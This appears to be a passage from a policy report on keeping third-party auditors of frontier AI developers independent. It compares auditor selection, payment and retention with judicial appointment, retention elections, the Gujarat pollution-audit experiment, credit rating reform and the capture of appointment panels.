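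The last possibility is to let the developer pick. It knows which applicants understand its systems, but it also has a reason to want a cheap and lenient auditor. A shortlist would limit the damage. In the example, a developer at 8 gets an auditor at 8 if it can choose any licensed auditor, as under the federal draft, but an auditor at 3 if it has to choose from the commission's three names.

Commercial arbitration lets opposing sides share in choosing who decides their dispute. In one common method, both sides veto and rank names at the same time. *On the Selection of Arbitrators* (2014) identifies problems with this method and proposes a shortlist procedure in which the two sides take turns. Coelho and Barberà, in *Compromising on Compromising Rules*, also let the parties help decide who writes the shortlist and how long it is.

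A regulator and a developer could use such a procedure to agree on an auditor. But arbitrators serve the two sides who choose them, while an audit is also for customers and the public, who would have no say in the choice. A regulator that wanted to avoid conflict and a developer that wanted a lenient report could easily agree on the wrong person.

If the developer makes the final choice, the audit also has to be compulsory. Under SB 813, a developer that disliked all three names could go without an audit, and no sixty-day limit would apply.

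## Assigning auditors to companies and paying them

Litigants in a Missouri court do not choose their judge, and the state pays the judge's salary whoever wins. Because these protections are already in place, the Missouri Plan covers only how judges get and keep their seats. A law on AI auditors would have to provide both protections itself.

Recent laws and bills generally leave both the choice and the payment of auditors to developers. Connecticut passed a law in spring 2026 that lets a state department approve up to five independent verification organisations (IVOs) in a pilot scheme. The FRONTIER Act, the successor to the Great American AI Act, reached the House of Representatives in July. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* points out that under both, developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them, much as the companies in the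 White House accord will.

### The Gujarat experiment

Some of the best evidence on taking the choice of auditor away from the audited company comes from factories in western India. In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat introduced yearly pollution audits for the state's dirtier plants. Each plant hired and paid an outside firm and received its report, which also went to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

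The regulator certified auditors, reviewed each team every two years and could strike off anyone who filed a false report. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Even so, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites auditors and plants as saying that an audit report could cost as little as $200, less than the cost of taking the measurements. California's new laws rely on similar safeguards, including state approval, rules of conduct and the threat of removal.

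The researchers and the regulator tried a different system in 2009 and 2010 at plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system and left 240 in the old one.

Plants in the new system had to use an auditor that the researchers assigned at random. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), compared with the 24,000 that other plants reported paying on average. This was enough to cover a proper audit and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditors' readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

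Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants in the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported 93 per cent of these plants as within the legal limit for airborne particles, but 59 per cent of the repeat readings were above it. The auditors' figures clustered just under the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention.

| Share of particle readings at 75 to 100 per cent of the limit | Old system | New system |
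|---|---|---|
| Auditors' reports | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat readings by the colleges | 19% | 14% |

Across all the pollutants, auditors in the old system falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent.

Six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than those in the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The drop was mostly in water pollution and came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants. A few extremely high readings in the old system account for part of the difference, which shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations if the top 1 per cent of readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed.

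Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to how the regulator punished plants. It threatened to close plants or cut off their power in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Plants slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest report. Better audits of AI developers would probably also change behaviour mainly where a bad finding has serious consequences.

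### Which part of the package worked

The experiment cannot show how much each change contributed, because every plant in the new system got all of them. There were too few plants to test the changes separately.

Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depends on the others. An auditor who was paid more but not supervised could still invent the readings. Repeat readings would do little if plants kept choosing their auditors, since a reputation for leniency would still bring in work. Random assignment would also fail if the fee did not cover the cost of an honest audit.

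There is weaker evidence on some individual parts of the new system. The pollution levels that its auditors reported rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, while those reported in the old system stayed flat. This suggests that the bonus helped, but the bonus cannot explain the whole effect because auditors in the new system had reported higher levels from the start. Auditors whose work had recently been checked also became more accurate at plants in the old system, perhaps because they realised that someone might check those too. There is no comparable evidence on the effect of random assignment alone.

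In Gujarat, nine firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked in both systems at once, and they reported more honestly at the plants in the new system. This is the most important result for the Missouri Plan. A nominating commission tries to find auditors with good character, but these firms' honesty depended on who chose, paid and checked them, so careful screening would probably not have fixed the old system.

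Gujarat adopted part of the package in January 2015, after waiting three years for the court's approval. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, software now assigns the auditors at random, so officials have no say in who audits whom, and plants pay a fixed fee. But 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) found that the repeat readings were still missing that year. Officials read the auditors' reports instead. The experiment did not test this reduced version, and the repeat readings may have produced much of the original effect.

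India has since extended random assignment to national environmental audits, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that the country also needs repeat audits and pooled fees, so that companies do not pay their auditors directly.

### Checking an AI auditor's work

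Repeating a check is harder for an AI model than for a factory. Two teams with the same equipment should get similar readings from the same chimney, but Brundage and colleagues warn that small differences in a model's version or settings can change test results substantially. A developer may also change the model between the two visits. The second team would need the first team's records and a frozen copy of the model it tested.

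The accuracy bonus transfers less well to AI audits, which include judgements about how serious a risk is. An auditor paid for agreeing with a second team would have a reason to leave out an unusual finding. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative in which the person paying the monitor secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. For AI, a regulator could arrange for a few people at a developer to plant a fault, such as a gap in the company's monitoring, and pay a bonus to an auditor who finds it.

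Auditors should also stay with a developer for more than one year, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for complex audits, where it takes time to learn a client's business. An assignment of two or three years would let an auditor learn a developer's systems, and a new lottery would then limit how familiar the two became.

### The Franken amendment

In a similar case, the US Senate once voted to stop Wall Street firms from choosing their own credit rating agencies. These agencies grade bonds and other debts by how likely the borrower is to repay. Investors paid for the ratings until about 1970, when the agencies began charging the issuers, the companies that sell the debt. Issuers wanted high grades and could choose which agency to hire.

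Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave their top grade to most of the mortgage securities they rated. *Credit Rating Agency Review Board* (Dyess, 2015) reports that they later cut 90 per cent of those rated in 2006 and 2007 to below investment grade.

Senators Al Franken, a Democrat, and Roger Wicker, a Republican, proposed a board under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that would assign a rating agency to each new security of this kind. Investors, who lose money when ratings are too generous, would hold a majority of the seats, and issuers, rating agencies and independent members would have at least one each. The Senate passed the proposal 64 to 35 in 2010 as an amendment to the Dodd-Frank Act, the main financial reform after the crisis.

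The rating industry objected strongly. When the two houses of Congress met to agree on a final text, Representative Barney Frank removed the board, saying it raised too many unanswered questions. The compromise, which is still in the U.S. Code, gave the SEC two years to study the idea. The SEC was then to set up an assignment system "as the Commission determines is necessary or appropriate", and to use the Senate's board unless it found something better.

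The study came out in December 2012, five months late. According to the law firm Orrick, it compared an assignment system with changes to an existing SEC rule and new ways of paying the agencies, and recommended a public discussion of all three. Inside Mortgage Finance's *SEC Report Reveals Doubts About Franken Credit Rating Proposal, Wants More Study* (2012) reported that the staff wanted more research before the SEC decided.

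At the SEC's *Credit Ratings Roundtable* in May 2013, one industry representative argued for better enforcement of existing conflict-of-interest rules. Martin Hughes, the head of a mortgage investment company, suggested that no agency should rate two deals in a row from the same issuer. Dyess replies that an agency would then try to please the issuer to win the deal after next. Gujarat's three-year limit had the same weakness, because a plant that had to change auditors could still choose the next one.

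The SEC let issuers keep choosing their rating agencies instead of adopting an assignment system. Kane (2020), then head of its credit ratings office, described an approach based on internal controls, disclosure and competition between agencies, with no preference for a particular business model.

Frank's doubts were reasonable, because nobody had tried such a board and even Dyess, who supports the idea, expects it to create new conflicts of interest. But the law also made inaction easy, because it set a deadline for the study but not for the system, and it let the SEC decide whether a system was necessary. Missouri's governor, by contrast, loses the power to appoint a judge after sixty days. A law on AI auditors should set a date for random assignment to begin, and let the agency replace random assignment only with another system that keeps developers from choosing their auditors.

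The amendment also left a gap because the board would have assigned only the agency that gave the initial rating. An issuer could presumably have bought a second, more favourable rating elsewhere. An AI developer could likewise hire a friendly auditor and publicise that report instead of the assigned auditor's. An AI law should let developers commission more audits, but only the assigned auditor's report should count towards meeting a legal duty or supporting a defence in court.

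### Letting insurers choose

The AI Frontiers essay proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance. The insurer would have money at stake, which would give it a reason to hire a strict assessor. Brundage and colleagues also see insurers as natural buyers of audits.

The usual objection is that insurers know too little about AI to price the risk. Cyber insurers had the same problem. They could not tell how common attacks were, because companies did not have to report most of them and often kept them quiet. The Institute for Law and AI explains that most early policies covered only data breaches, which state laws required companies to report. AI changes at least as quickly as hacking, and some insurers have asked governments to let them exclude AI risks from their policies.

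A law could require developers to report incidents, which would give insurers some of the missing data. Insurers may also have better reasons to invest in safety than the companies they cover. In another essay, the Institute for Law and AI gives the example of a fire-resistant house, which also protects the houses next door. The owner gains nothing from protecting the neighbors, but an insurer that covers the whole street does. An insurer that covered several AI developers might pay for safety research that no single developer would fund.

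These replies work better for ordinary accidents than for disasters. If a policy pays out at most $1 billion, the insurer loses the same amount whether an accident costs $2 billion or $200 billion. The developer would also choose its insurer and could look for one that hired lenient auditors, although that insurer would be risking its own money.

An article in Fortune (2026) argues that independent audits under the FRONTIER Act would allow an insurance market to emerge. If that is right, someone other than insurers will have to choose the auditors for the first few years.

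### A fund paid for by developers

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that developers pay into a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. The paper estimates that this would be $10 million to $50 million for each leading company, so six would provide $60 million to $300 million. For comparison, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body with more than 100 technical staff, has £66 million a year.

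An auditor paid by the fund would depend on it for most of its income, but no single developer could reward or punish that auditor. There are too few developers for an auditor to spread its fees widely, but this would matter less if the fund paid.

Developers could act together to influence the fund, because they all benefit from lenient audits and, if contributions are voluntary, can threaten to stop paying. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, should recruit the first members and provide the first money. They propose that an independent non-profit run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. That would help with the choice of assessors, but only a compulsory levy would remove the threat to stop paying.

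Capital spending is also an awkward basis for a levy, because a developer that rents its computers has much less of it than one that builds data centres, even if their models are equally dangerous. A levy on all spending on computing power, rented or owned, would be fairer and harder to avoid.

### Payment by government

A government could pay auditors from general taxation, as it pays judges. They would then have no financial reason to please a developer, but a government that wants its country's AI companies to succeed could cut the budget of an auditor who embarrassed them. Public salaries may also be too low to compete with developers' offers.

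Courts have dealt with the first problem by protecting judges' pay. For instance, the US Constitution forbids Congress from cutting a federal judge's salary while the judge is in office. A law could likewise fix an auditor's pay and budget for a full term. Higher salaries would be harder to justify to taxpayers, though a levy on developers could cover them.

Brundage and colleagues think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention, but they do not recommend any one model because there is so little evidence. The Gujarat experiment, one of the few studies they cite, tested random assignment with a flat fee from a central pool. That system is closest to a compulsory levy, which for now seems the best choice for the most serious risks. Insurers could still order their own audits.

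### One round of a hypothetical lottery

Suppose there are six developers, A to F, and a commission has approved five auditors, numbered 1 to 5. Each auditor can take on at most two developers. After the auditors disclosed their ties, the commission ruled out nine of the 30 possible auditor-developer pairs because of conflicts of interest.

The lottery should start with the developer that has the fewest eligible auditors. Only auditors 4 and 5 have no conflict with Developer A, the largest. If A went last, both might already have two clients, and nobody could audit A.

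| Developer, in order of the draw | Auditors with a conflict | Auditors still available | Auditor drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5 | 5 |
| B | 1, 4 | 2, 3, 5 | 5 |
| C | 2, 5 | 1, 3, 4 | 3 |
| D | 3 | 1, 2, 4 | 1 |
| E | 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 |
| F | None | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 |

Auditor 5 has two clients after the second draw, so it is no longer available to D, E or F. With these conflicts, the lottery will always give every developer an eligible auditor. A goes first, when every place is open. Each of the other developers has at least three eligible auditors with six places between them, and at most five of those places can be filled before its turn.

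The auditors can also check each other. Auditor 4 has no tie to A and only one client, so it could repeat a sample of auditor 5's tests at A. The draw for these checks should be separate, and its result should stay secret until the first audit is over. Otherwise the two auditors might agree to go easy on each other.

A lottery ignores expertise, so an auditor who specializes in biological weapons might get a developer whose main risk is cyberattacks. Lead auditors would have to hire specialists to fill such gaps. A lottery also guarantees work to mediocre auditors, since they no longer need a good reputation to win clients. The repeat checks would have to identify poor work, and someone would need the power to remove auditors who keep producing it.

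### When every auditor has a conflict

Developer A knows before the draw that it will get auditor 4 or 5. Suppose it offers auditor 4 a research grant and hires auditor 5 to test an unrelated product. If both accept, all five auditors have a conflict with A. Under a rule that only excludes conflicted auditors, no one is left to audit A.

This could also happen by accident. In the earlier example, half of the 24 candidates had a tie to the largest developer. If five auditors were picked at random from the 24, all five would have such a tie about 2 per cent of the time. With three auditors, the chance rises to 11 per cent.

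The simplest defence is to forbid approved auditors from accepting money or job offers from any developer during their term. Auditor 4 would then have to refuse the grant or leave the pool, and if it left, the commission could replace it before the draw. But some ties arise without the auditor's agreement, for example when A buys a company that already funds auditor 5. In that case, the auditor should have to give up the funding but stay eligible, and the common fund should make up the loss.

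If every auditor in the pool still has a conflict, the commission should look outside the pool. It could ask a government testing body, perhaps a foreign one, to lead the audit, though A may reasonably object on security grounds to giving a foreign government access to its models. If no such body can lead the audit, the commission could appoint the auditor with the weakest tie to A, such as a job there that ended several years ago. It should publish the tie and have a second team repeat much more than a fifth of the work.

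A should pay the extra cost of these arrangements, and its existing audit duties should continue in the meantime. If the law requires a finished audit before a new model is released, A would have to wait for one like any other developer, and would gain nothing by giving every auditor a conflict of interest.

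## Keeping or removing the appointee: retention votes and their substitutes

Even an auditor that is fairly appointed and paid from a common fund has a reason to soften its findings if the people they offend decide whether it stays. Under the Missouri Plan, voters decide whether a judge stays, in retention elections with no opposing candidate.

### How often judges lose

Twenty states hold retention elections for their highest court. Illinois requires a yes vote of 60 per cent, and the others require half. Justices have won 98 per cent of these votes since 1990, according to Ballotpedia's *State supreme court retention election results, 1990-present*. Ballotpedia's *An early look at state supreme court retention elections this year* (2026) reports nine defeats in seven states and an average yes vote of 71.5 per cent over that period.

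Missouri voters give their judges slightly less support. The state's Supreme Court judges averaged 66 per cent in 27 retention votes between 1990 and 2024, though none got less than 55 per cent. Patricia Breckenridge, the judge Leonard Leo had wanted Governor Blunt to turn down, got the two highest results.

Paul Wilson was the Missouri Supreme Court justice on the ballot in November 2026. He had written the opinion that let voters decide on a measure protecting abortion rights, and had dissented when the court allowed a new Republican map of congressional districts (Nichanian, 2026, *Your State-by-State Guide to the 2026 Supreme Court Elections*). Voters kept him, along with every judge up for a vote in two of the state's three appeals districts (Farhat, 2026, *Mid-Missouri voters retain Supreme Court justice, appellate judges*). Justices who had angered Republicans in Kansas, Oklahoma and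 Utah also kept their seats (Burness, 2026, *How the Blue Wave Powered Liberal Judges in Supreme Court Elections*).

All 61 judges on the ballot in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, also won. But a record 19 of them got less than 70 per cent, which put them within ten points of losing under Illinois's higher threshold (Herzog, 2026, *Every Cook County circuit judge wins retention, but voter scrutiny is growing*).

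### What drove the defeats

The best-known defeat was in California in 1986. Chief Justice Rose Bird had voted to overturn the death sentence in all 59 capital cases she had heard since 1978, and voters removed her and two of her colleagues.

The Iowa Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that the state had to let same-sex couples marry. Three of the seven justices faced retention votes in November 2010, and all three lost. *Judicial Retention Elections* (2012) cites a scholar who wrote that justices had never before met organised opposition in so many states in one election cycle. The other four Iowa justices came up for a vote later and kept their seats.

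| Election | Justices who had joined the marriage ruling | Yes vote |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Baker, Streit, Ternus | 45 to 46% |
| 2012 | Wiggins | 55% |
| 2016 | Appel, Cady, Hecht | 64 to 65% |

Three new justices who had taken no part in the ruling were also on the 2012 ballot, and each got 74 or 75 per cent, so the ruling probably lowered Wiggins's vote by about 20 points. Opinion on same-sex marriage was changing during these years, so time alone may not explain the later recovery. But Kansas justice Eric Rosen saw a similar drop and recovery over a different issue. He got 70 per cent in 2008, 53 per cent in 2014 after voting to overturn two death sentences, and 70 per cent again in 2020.

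The latest defeat was in Oklahoma in 2024, where conservatives campaigned against Yvonne Kauger, whom a Democratic governor had appointed. She got 49.8 per cent and became the first justice in the state's history to lose a retention vote. *Who's on your Oklahoma ballot*, from the anonymous newsletter GenXpletives (2026), puts the margin at about 7,000 votes and that year's spending by both sides at more than $3 million. If that margin is right, about 3,500 people changing their votes would have kept her on the court.

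Graham (2026) explains in *Voters to decide if Oklahoma's top judges keep their jobs* that Oklahoma's governor, like Missouri's, fills such a vacancy from a list of approved nominees. But the governor at the time was a Republican, so the judge's opponents could expect to prefer the replacement.

### Whether judges rule differently before a vote

Several studies have tested whether judges change their decisions as a vote approaches. In *Accountability and Coercion*, Huber and Gordon (2004) studied more than 22,000 criminal sentences in Pennsylvania, where trial judges face retention votes after winning their first term in a partisan election. They found that judges gave harsher sentences as their next vote drew nearer, and attributed at least 1,818 to 2,705 years of prison time to this effect, or roughly a month to six weeks per sentence. They argue that judges do this because most voters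 know little about a judge's work and are more likely to hear about a sentence that was too light than one that was too heavy.

*Judicial Decision Making* (Cohen, Klement and Neeman, 2015) also used Pennsylvania sentencing data, but found that lenient judges became harsher before an election while strict judges became milder, apparently because each group wanted to correct its reputation. The two studies differ on strict judges, but in both the election date affected how long people spent in prison. The 2015 result is more worrying for AI, because it suggests that the strictest auditors would soften their reports before a renewal decision.

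An uncontested vote can put as much pressure on judges as a contested one. *Judicial Independence and Retention Elections* (Canes-Wrone, Clark and Park, 2012) compared abortion decisions by state supreme courts from 1980 to 2006 under retention votes, partisan elections and nonpartisan elections. After allowing for lasting differences between judges and between states, it found that retention votes also pushed judges towards public opinion, sometimes as strongly as contested elections did.

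The pressure may be weaker in ordinary cases than in abortion cases, which many voters follow closely. Kansas uses partisan elections for trial judges in 14 districts and retention votes in 17. Gordon and Huber found that judges in the partisan districts gave harsher sentences than those in the retention districts.

### A formality that can still frighten judges

Some critics call the retention vote a formality because almost every judge wins. Others complain that it exposes judges to well-funded campaigns. Both complaints can be true, although they seem to contradict each other.

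Suppose one justice in ten faces an organised campaign and a fifth of those justices lose. Then 98 per cent of all justices keep their seats, which matches the real figure, but a justice who expects a campaign has a one-in-five chance of losing. The justice can avoid that risk by not making the ruling that would provoke the campaign, and election results would not show that the justice had done so.

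Some judges raise money in case they are attacked before a retention vote. IAALS reported that Michael Eakin, a Pennsylvania justice, had raised $427,000 for a vote in which he had no opponent.

Campaign spending can protect judges as well as threaten them. In 2024 progressives in Arizona tried to remove two justices who had upheld a nineteenth-century abortion ban, but the other side heavily outspent them. Both justices kept their seats with 58 and 59 per cent of the vote, well below the state's usual 73 per cent. On the same day Arizonans rejected a proposal to abolish most retention votes, so they apparently value the power to remove a judge even though they rarely use it.

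Campaigns to remove a judge can also fail badly. In 2026 the Utah Republican Party urged voters to remove Justice Jill Pohlman, whose court had blocked the legislature's attempt to repeal a ban on gerrymandering. She won close to 80 per cent of the vote in early returns (Gehrke 2026, *Despite being targeted by conservatives, voters keep Utah Justice Jill Pohlman*). An estimated seven in ten Republican voters supported her (Schott 2026, *The Utah GOP told voters to fire Justice Jill Pohlman*). But a judge about to make an unpopular ruling cannot know whether voters will react as they did in Utah or in Iowa.

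### Official performance reviews

Utah voters had a source of information besides the campaigns. A 13-member state commission reviews every judge before a retention vote. It surveys lawyers, jurors, court staff and litigants, sends observers into courtrooms, and publishes its findings on each judge's legal ability, integrity, temperament, procedural fairness and administrative skill.

In 2026 the commission recommended keeping every judge on the ballot but one, 56 of 57. The exception was Trent Nelson, who hears minor criminal cases in Weber County. Observers praised him, but some survey respondents found him impatient and demeaning, and all 13 commissioners concluded that he did not meet the standards. He was the only judge trailing in early returns, by 54 to 46 per cent. But voters do not always follow the commission. In 2016 they kept a judge whom it had voted 7 to 2 against retaining.

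Only two Utah judges lost a retention vote between 1985 and the 2026 election, but more have probably left because of a bad review. Judges who get a bad review usually retire before the vote, which keeps the review from becoming public, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Only one Utah judge on this year's ballot received a negative review* (2026). An AI auditor that resigned to keep a bad review private could still sell audits elsewhere, so an auditor's review should become public even if the auditor resigns.

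### Why voters could not do this for AI auditors

Nelson invited voters to watch him in court. An AI auditor could not invite the public to watch its work, because it works with model weights, security plans and incident reports that have to stay secret. At best, the public would see a summary of its findings.

It is also unclear who would vote. A model's users live in many states and countries, and someone it harms may never have used it. A state could put its own chief auditor on the ballot, but most voters would know only what the campaigns told them, and developers could easily fund the larger campaign. The roughly $3 million that both sides spent in Oklahoma is less than a third of the smallest yearly contribution a leading developer would make to Koivula and Tlaie's proposed fund.

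### Who could punish an auditor for a harsh finding

The nominating commission could decide on renewal instead, much as commissions in Hawaii and the District of Columbia decide whether to keep sitting judges. Commissioners could read an auditor's confidential reports, which voters could not. But whoever controlled the commission could refuse to renew an auditor as punishment for a harsh finding. Anger over an Iowa judge's ruling has years to fade before a retention vote, but an auditor that reports twice a year would always have a recent report when its renewal came up.

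The commission could score each auditor's work and publish the score, and it could be required to renew anyone above a set mark unless five of its seven members objected. Under that rule, the four commissioners whom California's governor would have appointed could not have dropped a high-scoring auditor on their own. Leaving renewal to the governor or legislature would be worse, since Bannon reports that judges who depend on politicians for another term show much the same distortions as judges who face voters.

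Bannon prefers a single long term for state supreme court judges. She cites a study which found that judges' rulings favored business more when business had donated to their campaigns, and that this tendency essentially disappeared in a judge's last term before mandatory retirement. An auditor who could not be reappointed would have nothing to fear from a commission or a minister. A future employer could still reward or punish the auditor, so a cooling-off period would have to follow the term.

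Limiting appointees to a single term removes reappointment as a reward for good work and forces people out just as they have learned the job. Running out of candidates is less of a problem for a small public office. If the state appointed one officer a year from the hypothetical pool of 18 lead auditors and nobody new joined, it could still fill a shortlist of three for 16 years. The limit is worse for organisations, since a firm that had to leave the field after one term would have little reason to train staff or build tools.

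Auditors could also stay in office until someone proves misconduct. Federal judges serve on these terms, as do the justices of Massachusetts, New Hampshire and Rhode Island, in some cases until a retirement age. For auditors, the law could list the grounds for removal as false statements, hidden conflicts of interest, security breaches and repeated failure in reviews, and state that a harsh finding is never one of them. Whoever decided whether a charge was true would then have the power to punish auditors.

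In 2026, Republican leaders in Utah opened their own inquiry into Justice Diana Hagen after the state's Judicial Conduct Commission had dismissed a complaint against her. The commission had conducted a preliminary investigation and called the allegations "misleading". Hagen then resigned, saying she did not want to put her family and friends through the public spectacle. A law on auditors should give decisions on complaints to one independent body and stop other officials from reopening a complaint without new evidence.

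California's agency will be able to remove auditors from its register for misconduct. Suspension is faster than a full hearing, which matters if an auditor has leaked a model's weights. But anyone can file a complaint, including a company that has just received a bad report, and even a short suspension could stop an audit when that would suit the company. Unless security is at stake, the auditor should be able to finish its current work under supervision. If it cannot, the agency should send in another auditor at once.

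Finally, several groups could vote on whether an auditor stays. Suppose insurers, business customers, independent researchers and consumer groups each had one vote, and removal required three votes. If a developer had an independent 30 per cent chance of winning over each group, it would get an auditor removed about 8 per cent of the time. In practice the chances would be linked, because one harsh report can upset several groups at once. A hospital, for example, may resent an auditor whose findings force it to stop using a model. The groups would also need access to confidential evidence, so this vote would work better as a check on a commission's decision to remove someone than as a regular election.

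| Method | Who could punish a harsh finding | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Renewal by the commission | A majority of commissioners | Published score, with five of seven votes needed to refuse |
| Single term | A future employer | Cooling-off period |
| Removal only for cause | Whoever rules on the charge | One independent body and a fixed list of grounds |
| Suspension from a register | The agency, perhaps after a developer's complaint | The auditor finishes its current audit, or another takes over |
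| Vote of several groups | Any three of the four groups | Use only to confirm a removal |

A single term with removal only for cause leaves the fewest people able to retaliate against a public official such as a state chief auditor. Renewal after a scored review suits the organisations that do the technical work, because it lets good ones continue and gives the public a way to drop bad ones.

### What a review could measure

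Utah's surveys would not work well for auditors, because the people who see an auditor at work are mostly the developer's staff. Their evidence should count only on matters that someone can check, such as missed deadlines or security lapses.

A repeat audit by a second team would be more useful, and Gujarat's experiment relied on repeat readings of this kind. Suppose the first team finds 12 faults in a developer's safeguards and a second team, working separately, finds 10, including eight that the first team also found. The first team caught eight of the second team's ten, so it catches about 80 per cent of faults. If its 12 faults are 80 per cent of the total, there are about 15. The second team found two of the three that the first team missed, and one is probably still undiscovered.

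This estimate assumes that the teams search independently and that every fault is equally easy to find. Two teams with similar training will tend to miss the same difficult faults, which makes both look better than they are. The regulator could help correct this by planting faults, because it would know how many it had planted.

The review could also count hazards discovered after the audit, whether through an incident or by outside researchers. It would be unfair to blame an auditor for a fault that the developer introduced later, or one that no known test could have revealed at the time. To identify such cases, the commission would need a record of what the auditor had access to, as well as the frozen copy of the model that repeat audits already require.

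False alarms have to count too, or an auditor could get a perfect detection rate by reporting everything as dangerous. A correct warning may be followed by no harm because the developer fixed the problem, so the second team should test disputed warnings on the old version of the model. A false alarm should count much less against an auditor than a missed fault, because an unnecessary week of testing does far less harm than an undetected flaw in a safeguard against biological weapons.

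### Why disasters make a poor score

Disasters are too rare to show which auditors are good, even though the public will care most about whether an auditor failed to prevent one. Suppose a serious accident follows one in every 100 audits by a careful auditor and three in every 100 by a careless one. If each examines two developers twice a year for five years, the careful auditor has an 82 per cent chance of having no serious accident in its 20 audits, compared with 54 per cent for the careless one.

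A rule that removed every auditor with an accident on its record would remove nearly one in five careful auditors and keep more than half of the careless ones. Telling a careful auditor from a careless one with reasonable confidence would take about 300 audits by each, or 75 years at four audits a year.

Judging auditors on smaller faults gives an answer much sooner. If a careful auditor catches 80 per cent of them and a careless one catches half, a test with 50 faults is enough. A pass mark of 33 would misjudge fewer than 2 per cent of either kind of auditor. An auditor who is good at finding ordinary faults may still miss the unusual one that causes a catastrophe, so the test should include some faults that are hard to find. After a disaster, the commission should reopen the audit and ask whether a careful team could have found the problem with the evidence available at the time.

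## How appointment panels are captured, and what makes capture harder

A commission that chooses auditors, scores their work and decides whether to renew them is an obvious target for anyone the auditors might embarrass. A developer with four friendly commissioners out of seven would not need to influence any auditor directly. Politicians have gained this kind of control over judicial commissions in several ways, most of which broke no rules.

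### What counts as capture

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss define capture in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013) as regulation that an industry has deliberately and repeatedly turned away from the public interest and towards its own. To prove it, a critic has to say what the public interest required, then show that policy moved from there towards what the industry wanted and that the industry's actions plausibly caused the move. This test is stricter than everyday use of the word, since people who lose a case often say that the other side has captured the court.

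It is hard to prove that industry caused a change that benefits it. When California's lawmakers removed the word "financial" from SB 813's test of independence, they helped assessors who depend on one developer for their income, but a critic would still need evidence that developers or assessors brought the change about. Lawmakers may have feared that nobody could meet the stricter wording. Their reason for removing the bill's commission is also unclear, since it had opponents in industry but would also have been expensive.

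Carpenter and Moss wrote about industries, but the test applies equally well to a political party that wants to control a nominating commission. They also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than no regulation would, from weak capture, where regulation still does some good. Only strong capture justifies abolishing or replacing a body, since a weakly captured one is worth repairing.

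### Changing who fills the seats

Each of Florida's judicial nominating commissions has nine members. Until 2001, the governor appointed three, the state bar appointed three, and those six chose three members of the public. A law passed that year let the governor, then Jeb Bush, appoint all nine. The bar still proposes names for four of the seats, but this constrains the governor only weakly because he can reject its list and ask for another.

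In Iowa, changing just one seat gave the governor's appointees a majority on the commission. It had 17 members: eight elected by lawyers, eight appointed by the governor, and a senior Supreme Court justice as chair. In 2019 the legislature replaced the justice with a ninth appointee of the governor.

Supporters of these laws argued that voters can punish a governor, but not the bar, for poor appointments. The argument has some merit, although few people choose a governor because of appointments to a nominating commission. Both legislatures could change the commissions' membership by ordinary law because their state constitutions allowed it.

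Neither law proves capture by itself, and later rulings are ambiguous evidence. In 2022 the Iowa Supreme Court overruled its 2018 decision that the state constitution gave strong protection to abortion. Five of the seven justices joined that part of the ruling. The new law may have contributed to the change, but the new commission had nominated only two of those five justices. The old commission had nominated the other three.

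### Filling lawful seats with allies

Arizona's governor could influence the appointment panel without changing the law. The commission for the state's appellate courts has 16 members, and the governor appoints all of them except the chief justice, who chairs it. The bar nominates candidates for the five lawyers' seats, and the state senate confirms the appointments. The constitution limits how many members may belong to one party, but independents don't count towards either party's limit.

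Early in 2019 the commission declined to nominate Bill Montgomery, the chief prosecutor of Maricopa County, for a seat on the state Supreme Court. Governor Doug Ducey then replaced some of the commission's members. When another seat opened a few months later, the commission nominated Montgomery, and Ducey appointed him in September.

This case comes closer to meeting the test than Florida or Iowa, because the same applicant got a different result within a year, after the commission's membership changed. There is still an innocent explanation, since Montgomery faced different competitors the second time and may have given a better interview. Critics would have a stronger case if they could show that Ducey asked the new commissioners about Montgomery before appointing them.

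For AI auditors, a seat reserved for "civil society" or "an academic" would be just as easy to fill with an ally. A governor could find an AI researcher who opposes almost all regulation, or one who wants to shut the industry down, and either would satisfy the wording of California's draft.

### Relying on the industry for experts, data and jobs

An industry can also gain influence over a panel without choosing any of its members. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that companies own nearly 80 per cent of the world's AI computing power and hire nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs. Many of the researchers who stay in academia need corporate partnerships to get computing time, which affects the questions they ask. Even METR gets computing credits from the developers it works with.

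The hope of a later job can compromise an inspector even when nobody offers a bribe. In 2010 the US Interior Department's inspector general reported that an inspector of offshore oil platforms had inspected one company's platforms four times while negotiating for a job there. He recorded no violations. The platforms may have been in good order, but his conflict of interest made his findings unreliable.

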